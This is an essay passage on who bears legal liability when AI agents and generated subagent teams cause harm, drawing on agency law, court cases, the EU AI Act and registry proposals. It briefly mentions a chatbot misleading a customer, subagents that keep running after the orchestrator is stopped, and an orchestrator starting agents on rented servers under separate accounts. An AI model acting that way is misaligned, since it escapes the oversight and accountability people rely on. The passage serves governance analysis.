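People tend to blame someone close to the accident and rarely conclude that nobody is at fault. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system in the same way, even if they barely controlled it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to handle a confusing situation. Attention afterwards went more to the pilots' mistakes than to the automation that had put them in that position.

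At the refund company, the obvious person to hold responsible is the employee who clicked "Yes", whose name is in the record. But they may have seen only a list of phases, or approved a different workflow weeks earlier. Few of Anthropic's testers refused a plainly dangerous command, so an employer has little reason to expect that a person at a prompt will catch a fault. It would be fairer to ask whether the employee had the evidence, time and authority to stop the launch. If not, whoever set up the approval process bears more of the responsibility.

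Spreading the blame more widely creates a different difficulty, known as the problem of many hands. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes how an AI agent's designers, providers and users may each bear some responsibility for a harm. In the refund case, each can truthfully say that their own contribution would have done no damage without the others. Kolt cites research suggesting that companies may deliberately arrange their supply chains to spread responsibility in this way.

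He also quotes a warning that autonomy can be used as an excuse. If people answer for an agent only to the extent that they control it, a company can reduce its liability by supervising less. A company that reads every generated program would then be in a worse legal position than one that reads none. Any workable rule has to avoid rewarding companies for supervising less.

### Why the law on subagents doesn't fit

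The common law already has a rule for people who act as agents and appoint other agents. Section 3.15 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent had agreed to do for a principal, and "for whose conduct the appointing agent is responsible to the principal".

If the refund company hired a claims firm, and the firm hired a freelancer who paid $500 to the wrong customer, the company could recover the money from the firm without having to find the freelancer or prove that the firm had chosen badly. The rule also limits when the firm may bring in a freelancer. According to Kolt, an agent can typically appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents, or if there is an emergency in which the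 agent can't reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests.

If the orchestrator took the place of the claims firm, the company could not recover the $500 from it, because it is a program with no bank account. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out that AI agents can't pay damages or appear in court, and *Operational Agency* (2026) describes the bar on suing something that is not a legal person as a bedrock principle of tort law. Section 3.15 passes responsibility from a subagent to whoever appointed it, so here it would make the orchestrator responsible for 44 subagents, and nobody could enforce that responsibility.

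Strictly speaking, the rule doesn't apply to software, because it covers only persons. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the *Restatement*, wrote in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* about twenty years ago that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent in law. It is an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the consequences under agency law are the same as for any other faulty tool. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who went off on a "frolic" of their own, but DeMott says a user has no such defence for a program.

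The customers don't need to work out which of 45 pieces of software made the decision, because every one of them was the company's tool. The company will find it harder to recover its own losses. If the agents had been human, it would have had a claim against the firm in the middle. Because the orchestrator is software, the company has to claim against the business that made it, relying on a contract or on product law.

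The comparison with a typewriter also fits imperfectly, because DeMott had in mind programs that carry out transactions within limits written into them, whereas an agent can write instructions for 44 more agents. Kolt therefore uses agency law to raise questions, such as whether a subagent should report only to the agent that created it or also to the human principal, and when an AI agent may appoint a subagent at all. The consent rule suggests a practical answer to the second question. A company could state in advance whether its software may create agents, for which tasks and how many. Any team created outside those terms would then be unauthorised from the start.

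Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, go further and argue against applying agency law directly to software, because its penalties and incentives work on people, who want to keep their money and their jobs. Desai and Riedl would use the law as a list of harms to prevent, partly through APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. For example, a payment service can refuse refunds above a limit, so nobody needs to punish the payment agent afterwards. If the limit fails, someone still has to pay for the resulting harm.

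### What courts and legislatures have done

So far, blaming the software has not worked. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (Schneier on Security, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, 2026). A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told people, just as it was for the rest of its website. A business that lets generated agents deal with customers should expect the same treatment.

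A major American ruling of 2026 also treated an AI agent as a tool, but with a different result. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose browser assistant shopped on Amazon for its users. On August 4, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a federal appeals court lifted an order that had kept the assistant off Amazon's site, because under the federal law on computer access it was the user who "accessed" the site. The law firm ZwillGen quotes the court as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

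Air Canada lost a case about its own tool, whereas in Amazon's case, treating the assistant as the user's tool helped the business that had made it. The maker of the refund orchestrator could try to use the reasoning in Amazon's case to argue that the refund company, as the user, did everything its agents did. That argument would stretch the decision, which interprets one statute and concerns an assistant that shopped at its users' direction. According to ZwillGen, the court noted that there was almost no case law on how to allocate responsibility for AI agents.

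Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Lyon Firm's *Who Is Legally Liable When an AI Agent Makes a Mistake?*, a page addressed to possible clients, describes this as a ban on using autonomy "as a shield against liability". A claimant still has to prove liability, and a defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

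A pending case may show how much a model's developer owes to strangers. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI after a series of alleged cyberattacks involving its models and agents, including one in July on the AI company Hugging Face. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. If the state wins on the claim about safeguards and monitoring, developers will find it harder to argue that only the user is responsible for what an agent does.

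### Duties before anything goes wrong

#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties in advance and divides them between two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Most of the demanding duties apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or assessing loan applicants. Refunding jackets is not a high-risk use, so the rules on human oversight wouldn't apply to the refund company, though they would apply to a company that used the same orchestrator to reject job applicants.

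Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for signs of trouble, disregard its output and stop it. They should also be aware that people tend to trust automated results too much. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

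The word "authority" is useful because it weighs against leaving oversight to a junior employee who can only approve. It is less clear how the rest applies to a generated team. A stop button that ends the orchestrator but leaves 40 subagents running would hardly be effective oversight, but the Act doesn't mention systems that assemble other systems while they run.

It is also uncertain who would be the provider of such a team. Under Article 25, a company takes over the provider's duties if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system or puts a general system to a high-risk use that its provider didn't intend. A modification is substantial if the provider's original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. The orchestrator's maker could say that it foresaw the creation of teams and assessed the orchestrator with that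 in mind, in which case it stays responsible for a team it has never seen. If each new team instead counts as a new system, the provider is the company that typed the request, which hasn't seen the team either.

The first reading is more practical, at least when the software creates only the kinds of team its maker tested, because no company can carry out a full conformity assessment for a team that exists for one afternoon. But this reading stretches the Act, which, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt found, assumes a system with a fixed boundary and fairly stable risks.

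The Act's bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for the listed uses until as late as December 2027.

#### Guidance in Singapore and the United States

Singapore published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout and help end users act responsibly. Accountability includes dividing responsibilities among the developer, the supplier and the company that deploys the agent, and choosing the points at which a person must approve an action. For the refund company, following the framework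 would have meant deciding before the launch who was responsible for the wording of generated instructions, which nobody did in the case described.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary standards. It began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre proposed a project on how to identify agents and authorise what they do. Courts often look at accepted standards when they decide whether a company took reasonable care, so even voluntary guidance can matter in a lawsuit. Once guidance recommends keeping a record of which agent started which, a company without one will find it harder to show that it took reasonable care.

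### Three ways to allocate the loss

Contract and consumer law already largely settle who is responsible to the wrongly refused customers. Other victims have no ready claim like this. For example, one faulty instruction could make the readers email customers' bank details to the wrong people, leading to fraud that costs the victims $3,000 in total.

Under negligence, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A well-known American test compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Failing to take the precaution is careless if

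B < P × L

If such a fault occurs in 5% of programs, and an employee can read the program for $40 and would always find the fault, the reading prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × $3,000 = $150. A company that skipped it would be negligent. Checking all 30,000 actions at the same hourly rate would cost $10,000. Even if that also prevented $600 of scattered losses from unrelated mistakes, no court using this test would require it, and the victims would bear the $600 themselves.

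Blycha and colleagues argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying that nobody could have predicted the faulty instruction. In the cases they cite, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it comes about, and it is foreseeable that software which handles bank details may leak them. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk that the company knowingly took on, which is almost the reverse of Matthias's argument. Kolt is less sure that foreseeability suits AI agents, because their behaviour is so hard to predict and outsiders can see so little of it. He finds a helpful model in another section of the *Restatement*, under which a principal is liable for negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. A similar rule for AI would cover the decision not to review.

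Strict liability makes the company pay whether or not it was careful. The company still wouldn't check every action, because paying $600 in damages is cheaper than spending $10,000 on checks. But because it now bears the $600 loss, it has a reason to look for cheaper precautions that no court would have thought to require, and to count the loss when deciding whether to use agents at all. The legal scholar Anat Lior arrives at strict liability by analogy with employers, who are liable for what their employees do at work. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), she would place much of the burden on manufacturers and allow for several principals to be liable together.

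Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether the party responsible for an orchestrator should be strictly liable for its whole swarm. They warn that companies may avoid agents altogether if they can't manage or insure that risk. Insuring it could be difficult. An insurer can average out the unrelated mistakes of many companies, but if thousands of them use the same model, one flaw can produce thousands of claims in the same week.

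The remaining option is to name a responsible person for every agent before it starts. This does not by itself compensate victims, but it gives someone a reason to ask awkward questions before the launch, and victims know whom to approach first. Whether it works depends on whom the company names. A manager who can change the budget, read the program and cancel the run is a sensible choice. If the company names whoever happens to be on shift, it is only deciding in advance who will be blamed for harm that person may have had no power to prevent.

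| Rule | Who pays | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever skipped a reasonable precaution; otherwise the victim | Precautions that a court would recognise | Victims have to prove carelessness from records they don't hold |
| Strict liability for the company using the agents | That company | Cheaper precautions, and fewer agents where losses exceed benefits | Large, hard-to-insure losses; little direct pressure on the maker |
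| Strict liability for the maker | The maker, if the product was defective | Safer products and defaults | The claimant may have to show a defect in something that changes with each run |
| A named responsible person | Nobody, unless another rule applies | Questions before the launch | The person may have had no real control |

A combination looks best to me in none of its pure forms, so the allocation has to follow the fault.

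### Dividing the bill for the refunds

Kolt proposes to allocate liability by each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to repair it. *Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly argues that responsibility should fall on whoever can best prevent, monitor or control the risk. Both principles are easier to apply to a particular fault than to the system as a whole.

The refund company is responsible for the rule about receipts. Only its staff knew that card statements were acceptable, and they could have said so in the request or looked for the rule in the program. The model's developer couldn't have known every shop's policy.

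The program's last line, however, silently drops the claims of any reader that fails. Anthropic ships this pattern in its sample program for Claude Code. A maker that ships such a pattern can correct it once for all its customers, while each customer would have to discover the problem separately. The maker also decides what the launch prompt shows and whether the records survive.

The developer of the model is best placed to deal with tendencies that appear whatever the instructions are, such as guessing when a request is ambiguous. Only the developer can retrain the model, and it may have test results that nobody else has seen. The company that makes Claude Code also develops the model, so there is no need to divide responsibility between maker and developer.

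Little of this may happen in practice, as in the case of the customer who received $150 too much for two jackets. All three parties contributed to that overpayment, but software contracts commonly limit what the maker owes, and nobody sues over $150, so the refund company will absorb the loss. One company can tolerate that, but if 10,000 companies using the same product each lose $150 this way, the total is $1.5 million. The maker has no financial reason to fix the fault unless those companies start to leave.

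Strict liability for makers is meant to correct this, and the European Union is introducing a version of it. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a producer is strictly liable even for a defect that arises from what the system learned after deployment. If a claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. This should help victims who can't reconstruct the actions of a team of agents that no longer exists.

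The directive wouldn't help anyone in the refund case, though, because it covers injuries to people, damage to their property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have dealt with fault-based claims, but the Commission announced its withdrawal in February 2025. Contracts and national law therefore still largely govern purely financial harm, the kind office agents are most likely to cause.

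Under agency law, an agent with special skills has to show the care that goes with them, so a product built specifically for refunds might face a stricter test than a general one. Kolt worries that large developers would respond by leaving specialised agents to smaller companies that would build them less safely.

Contracts could do more than they usually do now to assign liability in advance. Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter "liability firebreaks" before actions that can't be undone. One such barrier would hold each large payment until a business that can cover a loss has accepted responsibility for the payment. The orchestrator could write the instructions and choose the agents, but it couldn't accept the liability, so the parties would have to decide who bears any loss before the money left the account.

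### When there is no one to sue

All of this assumes the victim can find a company. Shruti Rajagopalan sorts agents into three groups in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). In the first, one firm builds and deploys the agent. In the second, the developer and the deployer are separate but known, which describes the refund company if it bought its orchestrator from someone else. In the third, nobody can identify either. She tests agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability on each group, and finds that all five fail in the third group because there is no one to bear the responsibility.

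If an orchestrator rents a server and starts an agent there under a separate account, part of a known company's team could end up in this third group. The company would still be responsible in principle, but a victim might never learn that the agent came from the company.

Some scholars propose giving AI agents limited legal personhood, so that they could sign contracts and answer for their own conduct. Rajagopalan thinks this misunderstands how legal personhood has worked. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but each had human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. An agent with only legal personhood would have no representative and no assets, and there would be no way to make it stop.

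She proposes borrowing from the rules for ships, aircraft and lorries. Someone would have to register an agent, prove its identity and show that they can pay for any damage it may do. The agent's history would have to be traceable, and authorities could suspend it. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting their own registry, would tie each agent to at least one identified legal person. This would include agents created by other agents, even copies.

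People who want to avoid liability won't register voluntarily, so the scheme depends on others turning unregistered agents away. Banks and payment services are best placed to do this, because most agents that cause financial harm have to use one of them. Filing 44 applications for a team of 44 agents that lasts an afternoon would be impractical. Instead, the company could register the orchestrator once and accept liability for every agent the orchestrator creates, and the payment service could refuse any agent that can't show it is covered by that registration.
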